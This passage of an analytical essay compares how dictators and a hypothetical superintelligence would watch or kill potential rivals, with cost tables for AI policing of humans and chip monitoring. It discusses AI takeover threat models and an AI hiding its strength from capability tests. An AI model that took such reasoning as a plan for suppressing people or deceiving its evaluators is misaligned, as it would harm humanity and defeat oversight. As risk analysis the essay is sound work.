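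The occupiers' reach across the whole of the Netherlands did not protect Jews there. Most people the KGB wanted to silence could satisfy it by keeping quiet, but Dutch Jews had no way to satisfy the occupiers. People in Xinjiang were in between. They could delete an app or stop praying in public, but they couldn't undo having used the app the year before, and the police could add new warning signs at any time. If people can't make themselves safe by behaving differently, monitoring has nothing to deter and mainly helps the ruler find them.

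China's local governments and the authorities in Xinjiang detained the people they identified, while Assad's forces killed many of the people they identified. The quality of the information does not explain this difference, because the Chinese police almost certainly had more information. Killing had fewer drawbacks for Assad's government, which was already fighting a civil war, than for China's, whose officials depended on peace and economic growth for their promotions. These drawbacks are *K* in the earlier model, and they seem to have affected whether a suspect died more than monitoring did.

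The same records can also serve rulers with very different aims. Dutch officials built their registers under a democratic government that had no thought of killing anyone in them. The German army invaded in May 1940, and within eight months the new authorities had ordered the registration of Jews. They took over information that already existed, so people in the Netherlands did not have to become easier to watch first.

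## What surveillance misreads and what it misses

The Dutch registers recorded facts that a clerk could check. A ruler looking for potential rivals wants to know what people intend, which nobody can look up. He has to infer it from what they say and do, decide how much evidence he needs, and rely on somebody to act on the result in time. At any step he may produce a false alarm, by classing a harmless person as a threat, or a miss, by failing to notice or stop a real threat.

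### What people hide

In September 1977 the CIA studied Iran and concluded that its ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was very secure. Sixteen months later he left the country for good. The Soviet Union had supported him until his last few weeks in power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) attributes such surprises to preference falsification, which means expressing a political preference in public that differs from the one you hold in private.

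In Kuran's model, each person chooses whether to publicly support the government or the opposition. *x* is how far he privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the share of people he expects to support it openly. Siding with the opposition gives him *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*), and siding with the government gives him *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*). *F* and *f* are the rewards of belonging to each side, such as company and social support, which grow with its size. *N* is the satisfaction of saying what he believes. In the simplest version, where all three functions are linear with the same slope and neither side starts with an advantage, he joins the opposition once *S* is above 1 − *x*. A man with an *x* of 0.7 will publicly support the government as long as he expects less than 30% of people to openly support the opposition.

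The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already described riots in a similar way. He gave each person a threshold, the proportion of the group that the person has to see join before joining. Suppose that, in a group of ten, one person will protest alone, another will protest once one other person does, a third once two others do, and so on up to nine. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all ten are protesting. If the second person needs to see two others instead of one, the first protests alone. A policeman who could read minds would find almost the same discontent in both groups, and he would have to know the second person's threshold exactly to tell which group was about to revolt.

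Kuran chose the revolutions he studied because they surprised everyone, so they can't show how often secret police foresee a revolt and stop it.

### What censorship systems learn from

Artificial intelligence may not help a ruler see through the pretence. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that repression spoils the data such a system learns from. A censorship model learns from examples of acceptable and forbidden posts. When people are afraid, they stop writing forbidden posts, so the model has few examples of them to learn from and performs worse. Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an earlier abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

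Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a Chinese social media company's model that scores how politically sensitive a post is. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that training on more of the same censored data barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could speak more freely, improved accuracy significantly. Yang found that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when censors most need accuracy. People also invent puns and euphemisms to get past the filters, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, so last year's examples become less useful.

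These results are about recognising forbidden posts, which is a different task from predicting who will rebel. A ruler who reads private messages may also get franker material than a censor who reads public posts, but people may become guarded in private too if they know he is reading. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* describes an experiment in which more than 500 students at two Chinese universities each read about digital surveillance, human informers or no surveillance. Both kinds of surveillance made them less willing to express political views or protest, and made them expect fewer other people to protest. Informers also damaged their trust in each other and in the regime. Digital surveillance did little of this damage, which makes it easier to expand.

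Officers who know that people hide their views may stop trusting good behaviour, which would leave a harmless person no way to clear himself. On 31 August 1989, Erich Mielke warned his regional Stasi chiefs that East German sympathisers of the Republikaner, a West German far-right party, had learned from experience and disguised themselves very well. He said officers should not let a clean appearance and quiet manner fool them, according to the record published by the Stasi Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents.

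### Reading faces and text

Some researchers have tried to measure loyalty without relying on what people choose to say. In the summer of 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center in China posted a video about a device that combined readings of facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity. According to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party members*, the centre claimed it could judge how well party members concentrated on political education and absorbed it, and how grateful they felt to the party. The centre deleted the post after a public outcry. Asia Financial, citing a report in The Times, reported that the centre had monitored 43 party members.

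Someone could pay close attention to a lecture because he is loyal, or because he knows a machine is measuring his attention. To test whether the device can distinguish these cases, the centre would need a group of members whose loyalty it already knew, and the party lacks that information.

Psychologists also doubt that faces are a reliable guide to feelings. In a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people do not consistently show the same emotion with the same facial movements, and that people often scowl when they are not angry. The evidence on brain signals is thinner. PsyPost's *Early brain responses to political leaders' faces appear unaffected by partisanship* describes a study that found no significant difference between people's first brain responses to leaders of their own party and to leaders of the other party.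 The study did not test for loyalty, and better instruments might find a signal it missed.

Text reveals more, because large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, can infer where an anonymous writer lives, what he does and roughly what he earns. One system that Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* extracted such personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy. Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each person's posts to a model that could search the web. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly declined to answer in the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

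People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying very hard to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for dissidents. But the experiment shows a way around some preference falsification, because people often say what they think when they believe they are anonymous. They cannot take back everything they have already posted, though they can be more careful in future.

A ruler's task is hardest when almost nobody in the data is the person he wants. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, one version of their method would still find 9% of true matches, and 90% of the names it gave would be right. It would achieve that accuracy by giving no name in most cases, and so would miss the other 91%. Even this estimate is shaky, because the method could wrongly name someone for only about one account in a million, and the experiment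 had only 5,000 accounts without a match. If a test of that size produced no errors, the true error rate could still easily be 1 in 5,000, which would make most of the names wrong.

Identifying who wrote something is also easier than predicting what that person will do, because an account already has an owner and investigators can sometimes check whether they have the right one.

### Eight million false alarms

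Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would try to build a rival to the ruler. A test that identifies all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless people would produce about 8 million false alarms. The table shows what happens as the test improves.

| Harmless people the test is wrong about | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 0.01% |
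| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 99% |

Whether the ruler watches or kills the 8 million depends on how much he could lose. Under the original numbers in the earlier model of watching and killing, a ruler would watch a person with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a threat, but a ruler with a thousand times as much to lose would kill him. Without the test, each person's chance would be 1 in a million, and the second ruler would watch everybody without killing anyone. With the test, he would kill the 8 million harmless people along with the 8,000 real threats. So an impressive-sounding test could lead a ruler to kill millions of people he would otherwise only have watched.

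He would do better to test the flagged people again. A second test with the same accuracy would leave about 8,000 harmless people under suspicion, and a third would leave about eight. But this works only if the tests' errors are independent. If an engineer fails the first test because she buys a lot of computer chips for honest work, she will probably fail the others for the same reason.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to dictatorships. If ten people in a million are threats, a system that is 99% accurate will flag about 10,000 harmless people. The ruler can demand stronger evidence before he acts, but then he will miss more of the ten. The paper calls this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Having people check each alarm reduces errors but is slow. If one check took an investigator a working day, 32,000 investigators would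 need about a year to get through 8 million alarms.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, since the last row of the table has only 80 false alarms, though a ruler cannot know whether any evidence would separate the 8,000 from everyone else that cleanly. Computing power could also make the checks much cheaper. At the price of Lermen and colleagues' searches, 8 million checks would cost between $8 million and $32 million. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they avoid them, so a test that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

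### The people who do the watching

Surveillance systems also depend on officials, who have their own reasons to misreport. As Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, local officials may hide incidents when their superiors want stability, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. They can also falsify the data used to monitor people. During the pandemic, China used a phone app to give people a colour code for their risk of infection. In 2022, when depositors at some rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to protest about their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them, so that the central government's record of who was infectious included people whom officials wanted to keep at home.

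*Preventive Repression* (2019), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, models a related problem between a ruler and the security agents who prevent opposition for him. The agents can use their position to gain political influence, which reduces the ruler's benefit from holding power. They can also enrich themselves through corruption, which takes nothing from him directly. In the model, the ruler is more likely to stay in power if the agents can seek only influence than if they can also choose corruption. He therefore has a reason to care about bribes even when other people pay them.

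One solution is to watch the agents too. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang, who calls the result a "two-layer panopticon". (A panopticon is a prison in which one guard can see any cell.) Chinese cities employ grid workers, each of whom monitors households and settles disputes in a small area. Many must now carry phones that track their location, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang and his team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to identify which cities had bought this technology. Protests became less common in cities that monitored their grid workers.

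Cities that bought the equipment may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, so the tracking may not explain the whole effect. Tracking also catches laziness more easily than dishonesty, because a location record can show that a worker visited a building but not that what he wrote about the residents is true.

### East Germany in 1989

A ruler can have good information about his opponents and still fail to stop them. On 1 June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups in East Germany, with roughly 2,500 members. It judged that about 600 of them held leading positions and about 60 formed a "hard core", several of whom it named. The Stasi's report, translated by German History in Documents and Images as *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, describes such groups as manageable and controllable.

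The figures were probably about right. According to the Stasi Mediathek, the Stasi branch whose work included dealing with the opposition had almost 1,500 full-time officers that October, more than one for every two activists on the list. Some opposition groups had informers among their leaders. When activists founded a Social Democratic party that autumn, the Stasi obtained a draft of its founding document, presumably from Ibrahim Böhme, who had typed it.

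The Stasi also knew that the mood was getting worse. At the meeting on 31 August where he warned about disguises, Mielke asked one of his generals whether another 17 June was about to break out, according to the Stasi Mediathek's *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*. He meant the 1953 uprising, which Soviet troops had crushed. By 11 September, the service was telling the leadership that party members were hardly different from anyone else, according to a collection of Stasi reports from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive.

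The Stasi could not foresee how many other people would join. Its June count had left out sympathisers, and within a few weeks in October and November the opposition became a mass movement. On 8 October, after protests in Leipzig, Dresden and other cities, Mielke ordered his officers to be fully ready and to prepare "offensive" measures against crowds. Nine days later he joined the rest of the party leadership in forcing out the head of state, Erich Honecker. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

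Mielke had the officers, the weapons and the names, but according to a Bundesarchiv history of the Stasi's last decade, changes abroad, in East German society and inside the security apparatus together ruled out crushing the protests. Better surveillance would not have changed any of these. The leaders might have learned earlier how many people were ready to march, but they would still have needed somebody willing to stop the marchers.

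### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

China's government had far better technology in November 2022, when protests against its pandemic restrictions broke out in several cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed their anger without any words for a filter to catch. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, a system designed to identify individuals struggled to contain so many people with the same grievance. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules, although the cost of enforcing them had also become a serious burden.

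Surveillance was too slow to prevent the 2022 protests, but the government stayed in power, and its police could still use it to find people afterwards. They detained or put pressure on some of those who had taken part. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also stresses that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, above all in Xinjiang. A ruler who fears that someone will build a machine more powerful than he is may not get a chance to make arrests after surveillance fails.

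A government that is willing to kill may both watch people and kill them when watching fails. Iran had installed cameras that used artificial intelligence to catch women who broke its dress code. The cameras did not stop women from defying the code or prevent an enormous uprising in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by having its forces and foreign militias shoot protesters, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

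### Small risks over a long time

A ruler who expects to stay in power for centuries has to worry about very unlikely failures. If there is an independent chance *q* each year that a rival gets past his monitoring, the chance that this happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*.

| Chance of failure each year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
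| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A dictator who hopes to die in office can ignore a yearly risk of one in a million, while a machine that planned to last a million years could not. But if the yearly risk starts there and halves every century, the total never exceeds about 0.02%, however long the ruler lasts. A ruler who keeps improving his monitoring can therefore accept some risk at the start.

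Monitoring failures are more dangerous when they happen together. Suppose a ruler watches 1,000 data centres, the monitoring at each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and he can deal with ten failures at once. On average, monitoring fails at one centre a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten in the same year is about 1 in 100 million. If they all come from a single flaw in software that every centre uses, either all 1,000 fail together or none do, and the chance is 1 in 1,000. The average is still one failure a year, but the ruler is about 100,000 times more likely to face more than he can handle.

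Opponents make this worse, because once one finds a gap, others can use it. Granovetter's thresholds have a similar effect. People who stayed at home for years may all protest in the same week because they see each other doing it, as East Germans did in 1989.

### What more intelligence could change

Some of these failures happen because nobody reads or connects the available information in time. A superintelligence could do much better by identifying who wrote anonymous posts, checking millions of alarms quickly and building more accurate tests. It might also replace officials who fake reports and soldiers who might refuse to shoot, if it could trust the machines that took their place. Running copies of the same system everywhere might solve the problem of disloyal agents, but the copies would all have the same blind spots.

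In *Authoritarianism could poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data cannot alone solve the problem of bad data under authoritarian rule. The argument is convincing for a system that learns from what frightened people write. A superintelligence might rely less on their words and more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as chip deliveries or electricity use. People would adapt to that too, and the AI researcher Nate Soares expects humans to try to subvert any monitoring, but they would find it harder to hide a power station than their opinions.

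Kuran's model suggests that knowing people's preferences would not be enough to predict political upheavals, although he told the magazine Persuasion that upheavals would not surprise us if those preferences were "written on their foreheads". What people do also depends on how many others they expect to join them, and they may not know how many they would need until the moment comes. More intelligence could improve a superintelligence's estimate of the chance that a woman will one day build a rival, but it could not remove the uncertainty. Even if the superintelligence correctly put that chance at 1 in 1,000, it would not know whether she will, because, like many of the people Molotov feared, she has not decided.

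This matters much more for screening than for interdiction, because a ruler who only wants to stop people from building large data centres can wait until construction starts.

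## What it would cost a superintelligence to watch everyone

A superintelligence that wanted to prevent a rival could watch people or kill them, and Nate Soares thinks killing would be easier. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he mainly argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them by using up the energy and materials they live on, but he also points to the danger that humans would build a second superintelligence.

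Soares thinks the AI could take humans apart for materials more easily than it could protect all its infrastructure against whatever they built next. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" In a footnote he makes much the same argument about monitoring, which would have to detect and stop every attempt while people did their best to subvert it.

### The replies to Soares

A commenter under the post, apparently the researcher Carl Shulman, answers the footnote. The commenter argues that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to each human, because running them would not take much energy compared with what the human gets from food. The police would be copies of AI systems and robots that the AI's society already used everywhere else, and they could also help run the place where the humans lived.

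In another comment, Paul Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it far below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He was describing a very powerful AI, and he thinks a weaker one might well find it easiest to kill most people.

| Claim | Reasons given for it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
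| Soares: killing is easier than monitoring | Humans have already built one superintelligence, and they would try to subvert the monitoring | Monitoring that survives these attempts would be hard to build, and killing everyone would be easy |
| Shulman: several police per human would cost little | The police would be copies of existing machines and could do other work | Humans could not subvert those machines |
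| Christiano: safety from humans would cost less than a trillionth of resources | None beyond the size of the civilisation's advantage | The AI already has far more resources than humans have today |

Shulman calls the machines "impregnable", which Soares doubts. An AI that ran the world would probably need secure machines even if no humans were left, to protect itself against faults and other AIs. So it might already have done most of the work of developing them. But people living among the machines would have more chances to study them and look for weaknesses.

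Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The page of its online supplement that asks most directly whether an AI might spare people, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, predicts that the AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources and does not discuss monitoring. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an index to part of the supplement, refers readers to the printed book for the AI's motive and previews two central points, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly.

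Neither point answers the argument about police. Soares also stressed resources on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, saying that people tend to die "as a side effect" when an AI uses the world for its own ends. If he is right, there would be nobody left to watch, so the resources needed for watching people hardly matter.

### How much power the police would need

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts. The brain uses only 20 of those watts, according to 80,000 Hours' interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. If AI became as efficient as the brain, five AI police would together use as much power as one human body.

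Today's machines are far less efficient. A recent AI chip can draw around 1,000 watts, and nobody knows how many such chips a superintelligent policeman would need. The table compares three ways of watching 8.3 billion people, the population that Lawfare gives in an article about the book. It assumes that humans now use energy at a rate of 20,000 gigawatts (GW), and that one 1,000-watt chip can read 10,000 tokens a second. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

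| Method | Power per person | Total power | Share of current human energy use | Share of the sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a transcript of everything people say | 0.025 watts | 0.2 GW | 0.001% | 1 in 2 million trillion |
| Five police per person, each as efficient as a brain | 100 watts | 830 GW | 4% | 1 in 460 trillion |
| One of today's chips per person, running all day | 1,000 watts | 8,300 GW | 42% | 1 in 46 trillion |

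The middle row supports Shulman's comparison, and counting the sunlight needed to grow food strengthens it. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food energy, feeding a person who uses 100 watts takes 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity could run the five police on 500 watts of sunlight.

But 4% of the world's energy use is far more than a trillionth, so Christiano's figure becomes plausible only once the AI has many times the resources humans have now. Soares expects the AI to get them, and his post imagines it enclosing the sun to collect its energy. An AI that had done this could run one of today's chips for every person with much less than a trillionth of its power.

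Enclosing the sun would also leave the Earth frozen. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about one part in two billion of the sun's output, so letting it through would take around 200,000 times as much power as the five police per person. Keeping people in heated shelters would take much less. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. An AI that contained people would have to keep them alive as well as police them, and keeping them alive might well take more resources.

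### The price of listening to everyone

A cheaper system would record what people say and have a language model read it. In *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (2007), Matthias Mehl and colleagues found that university students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If everyone in the world speaks that much, each person produces about 21,000 tokens a day. At 150 words a minute, that is about 1.8 hours of speech, which a machine would have to transcribe before a model could read it.

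The prices below are round numbers, close to what some companies charged in 2025. Transcription costs 4 cents per hour of speech. A million tokens of input costs 10 cents with a small model and $5 with a leading one.

| Step | Per person per day | Everyone, per day | Everyone, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | 7 cents | $590 million | $215 billion |
| Reading it with a small model | 0.2 cents | $18 million | $6.5 billion |
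| Reading it with a leading model | 11 cents | $885 million | $323 billion |

The whole job would cost about $220 billion a year ($27 per person) with the small model and $540 billion ($65 per person) with the leading one. A system might have the small model read everything and pass only suspicious conversations to the leading one. These totals exclude the microphones and assume that the model reads each day's words once and writes almost nothing. Finding a plot discussed over several weeks would cost more. If the small model reread the past 30 days every day, the cost of running it would rise from $6.5 billion to nearly $200 billion.

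The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more thorough system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and human officers would check what it found. Bostrom wrote that if this cost about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1% of its economic output. The $140 figure is hypothetical, but it is a useful comparison because transcribing and reading everything people said would cost less than half as much, even with the leading model.

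In Christiano's comment, a trillionth of humanity's resources is $100 a year. Listening to everyone with the small model would cost about two billion times that, so his estimate again depends on a civilisation much richer than today's. Still, the cost would be less than 1% of the world's current output, which would not discourage a ruler who feared losing everything.

Listening also does much less than Shulman's police would. It gives a ruler information, but somebody still has to reach the data centre in time. People who knew about the microphones could write notes or agree on a code, and a model reading transcripts would miss both. An AI policeman in the room might notice both and could take the notes away.

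### How reliable the watching would have to be

Suppose the AI uses a trillionth of its resources to watch people, and this leaves a one in a billion chance that a rival takes everything else. Its expected loss is about a billionth of its resources. Only about a thousandth of that loss comes from the watching, and the rest comes from the remaining risk of a rival.

Christiano meant both of his numbers as upper limits, and a serious inconvenience is less bad than losing everything. Going by the arithmetic, though, an AI in this position should spend more on watching. If doubling its spending always halved the risk, it would do best to spend about 32 times as much, which would reduce the expected loss to about 6 parts in 100 billion. The extra spending would be wasted if more police did not reduce the risk, for instance because they all had the same flaw.

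So the disagreement is mostly about *r*, the share of threats that watching fails to stop in the earlier model, and not about the resources watching would take. The AI would also struggle to measure *r*, because it could stop the first 1,000 attempts to build a rival and still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It could test its systems against simulated attackers or try to prove its software flawless, but a proof would not cover weaknesses in anything the AI had wrongly assumed to be safe, such as the chips running the software. Even small risks add up if people remain alive for a very long time.

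Even if watching people were reliable and took very few resources, an indifferent AI might still kill them, because killing might take even fewer. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, argues that a superintelligence with a large enough advantage could use few resources to guard against any danger from humans while letting them live, but that this depends on the AI caring somewhat about whether humanity survives. Christiano similarly expects even a slight preference for or against people to matter more than the resources at stake, because his figures for those resources are so small.

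### Watching chips instead of people

If the AI fears only a rival AI, it may not need to watch most people. As far as anyone knows, training a powerful AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than a conversation. A data centre with 100,000 chips of 1,000 watts each needs 100 megawatts for the chips alone, about as much as 80,000 American homes use on average. It also needs cooling equipment and a large connection to the grid.

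New chips are even easier to control because only a few factories make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A superintelligence that controlled the factories could stop the supply, and anyone who wanted to replace them would have to rebuild much of a global industry without being noticed.

Governments that wanted to limit AI would have a similar problem, since they would need to check on each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), describes six ways they might do this. States could use security features inside the chips, attach separate monitoring devices to them, or rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. These methods are for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against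 determined cheating.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, published a stricter proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, governments would track AI chips, limit the size of training runs and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

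A superintelligence would have some advantages over these governments. Baker and colleagues want inspections that protect each side's secrets, but a superintelligence in control of the world could inspect whatever it liked, or confiscate the chips.

This kind of watching, which is interdiction with very little screening, would also use much less power. Suppose there were 10,000 sites to guard, and the AI put 1,000 police at each, all as energy-efficient as a human brain. Together they would use 0.2 GW, about 1/4,000 of what five police for every person on Earth would use.

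### Hidden and small-scale computing

How much a small hidden group of chips could achieve depends on how much computation it takes to train a rival. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The table uses an assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, which is roughly what an H100 might reach in practice.

| Operations needed | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
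|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 500 years | 8 years | 1 month |
| 10^24 | 5 years | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10^22 | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |

The AI could ignore 16 chips in a basement if training a rival took 10^26 operations or more, but not if a better training method cut that to 10^22. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or how far better methods could reduce it. The human brain runs on 20 watts, so that is enough for human-level intelligence, and a machine that used so little would not stand out on an electricity meter. The efficiency that makes AI police cheap would also make a rival easier to hide. The rival would still have to defeat a ruler with far more computing power, so it might still lose.

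People could also try to avoid large sites by combining ordinary computers. A million gaming computers, each contributing 10^13 useful operations a second, could in principle complete 10^26 operations in about four months. They would have to exchange a lot of data, and a superintelligence that controlled the internet could look for the traffic or cut it off. A million owners would also have to agree to take part without anyone revealing the plan.

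A trained model is easier to hide than the chips that trained it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, so it would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold and run the model, fewer than the proposed limit of 16. This would matter most if people had kept a copy of the superintelligence or of an earlier version, since they could try to change its goals instead of training a new one. To prevent this, the superintelligence would need to find the drives or account for nearly every advanced chip that already existed.

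The institute's draft agreement also bans some research to guard against better training methods, which means watching researchers as well as machines. A superintelligence might have to do the same. But if it controlled most of the chips, an ordinary person would have almost no chance of building a rival, and in the earlier model, someone whose chance is low enough is not worth watching or killing. The AI could concentrate on people who knew how to use a few hidden chips.

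If there were a million such people, five police for each would use 0.1 GW, about 1/8,000 of the power needed to watch everyone this way. The AI would also have to watch whom they taught, because anyone who learned enough from them would become a potential rival too.

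## When killing would be cheaper for a superintelligence

An AI could avoid most of this watching by killing people, but killing has its own disadvantages. The first is that the AI would lose people it depends on.

### The people who keep the power on

An AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself, according to an essay by the research group AI Impacts. Its computers need electricity, and people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Its chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves suppliers all over the world. Each step depends on a few companies, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

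A very intelligent AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice. Even robots with good hands would have to learn each trade. An AI running its own chip factory would also be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. The AI could persuade or force the existing workers to carry on, but that would mean controlling a great many people in different countries.

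One reader objected that the essay overlooks partial solutions. For example, if the AI could do its essential work on a tenth of the world's chips, it could keep the rest as spares, which would give it years to learn how to make more.

In 2026 AI still depended on people. Chip factories were highly automated, but people installed and repaired the machines. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expects this dependence to shrink as AI improves, and to end if AI can do all human work and robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. He assumes this rather than deriving it, and recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still requires humans.

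We can also use Mohseni's bargaining model to calculate what an AI would lose by killing everyone. We measure everything as a share of what the AI could produce if it had all the world's resources and full human help. Here *x* is the share of resources that humans use, *d* is the share of output the AI would lose without human help, and *g* is the share it would lose in a conflict. By killing everyone, the AI would lose *d* + *g* but gain the resources that humans were using, so its net loss would be *d* + *g* − *x*.

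Suppose that humans use 10% of resources, which the AI could take by killing them. If it would lose 60% of its output without them and another 5% in the fighting, killing them would leave it 55% worse off. If better robots reduced these losses to 2% and 1%, it would gain 7%. It would then benefit from killing people even if none of them could ever threaten it.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Thompson is more hopeful. He compares the AI to a ruler who taxes his subjects instead of robbing them, because robbed people produce less. Suppose the AI can either take 100 this year and 5 in every later year, or tax people 30 every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's income at least 74% as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be this patient.

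His argument works only if people keep making something the AI wants. He thinks they might, even if the AI is better at everything, because the AI could have more valuable uses for its computing power. But as Mohseni points out, what people add also has to be worth more than the resources they use. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

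An AI that depended on some humans, such as power station workers, could spare them and kill others. Engineers who know how to make advanced chips would be hard to replace, but they are also among the people best able to help build a rival, so the AI would have the same problem with them as a dictator has with a competent minister.

### Failed attempts and survivors

People who realised that an AI was trying to kill them would fight back, and a weak AI might lose. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this situation. Fighting is wasteful, so both sides usually do better with a deal. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 50 and the humans with 30, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 and the humans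 the rest.

Such a deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win, which is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure. It can also fail if the AI is growing stronger. If its chance of winning will be 95% next year, it will then insist on at least 85, leaving humans with at most 15. Humans who care mainly about the long run would do better to fight now. The AI might expect this and attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game with two stable outcomes, one where neither side attacks and one where both do.

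An AI in this position can also hide its strength. In Mohseni's model, if humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by appearing weak, provided that hiding is a small enough burden and the tests are unlikely to expose it. This is true whether or not the AI means humans harm.

Killing people early would expose the AI. In a discussion of his Redwood Research notes on deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt argues that mass killing could provoke a stronger response when the AI might otherwise gain power quietly. He points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Other commenters reply that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want people to rule over.

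Even a successful attack might leave survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes how his team tried to work out whether and how an AI could kill everyone. They concluded that all the world's nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, because people are too numerous and spread out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone. But some communities would isolate themselves from a disease, and the AI would have to reach them while keeping itself running without human help.

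These survivors matter more to humanity's future than to the AI's safety. Suppose a million people know how to build a rival with a few hidden chips, and they die at the same rate as everyone else. About 100 would survive, in a world without chip factories or public electricity. But they might be better than average at surviving, and some could have a stored copy of a powerful model. The AI would still have to look for them, so killing would reduce the number of people it has to watch but not end the monitoring.

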